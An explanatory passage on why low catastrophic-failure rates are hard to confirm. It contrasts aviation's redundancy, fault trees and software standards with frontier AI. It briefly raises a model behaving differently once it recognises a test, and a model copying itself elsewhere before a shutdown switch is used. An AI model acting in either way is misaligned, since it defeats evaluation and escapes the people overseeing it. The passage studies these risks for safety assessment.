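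The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same request may amount to little more than one trial, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Real attackers search for a request that works and then share it, rather than picking requests at random. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials also starts again when the developer changes the model, since the new version may fail where the old one did not.

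### How aviation gets past this limit

Aircraft makers instead multiply the known failure rates of parts that must fail together before anyone dies. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

1 in 30,000 × 1 in 30,000 = 1 in 900 million.

Confirming the rate for each computer takes about 90,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft could fly in under four months. Redundancy shortens the test from a thousand years to a few months, as long as the failures are independent.

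For larger systems, engineers draw a fault tree, starting from the accident and working back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to the American reactor study of 1975. The fault-tree calculation goes wrong when a single event disables several parts at once. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines, but 112 people died after the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

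Aviation does not use this method for programming errors. A metal part wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, therefore prescribes how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test code, rather than assigning the code a failure rate. Its requirements are strictest where a fault could be catastrophic.

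Backup software is less reliable than backup hardware because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Frontier AI has the problems of ordinary software and some of its own. A fault tree requires a list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can draw up this list for a reactor or a spacecraft, but not for a general-purpose system used in open-ended settings. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the mistake. Current AI models, as Touzet and colleagues note, have no separately designed parts that engineers could test individually, as they would test a valve. A second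 copy of the same model is a poor backup because it will tend to make the same mistakes. A model from another company may be better, but it has probably learned from much of the same text.

Some equipment around a model meets aviation's conditions. An engineer could test a data centre's power cut-off switch 300,000 times and, if it never failed, conclude that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from that failure rate, the engineer would also need the chance that somebody notices the danger in time to use the switch before the model copies itself elsewhere.
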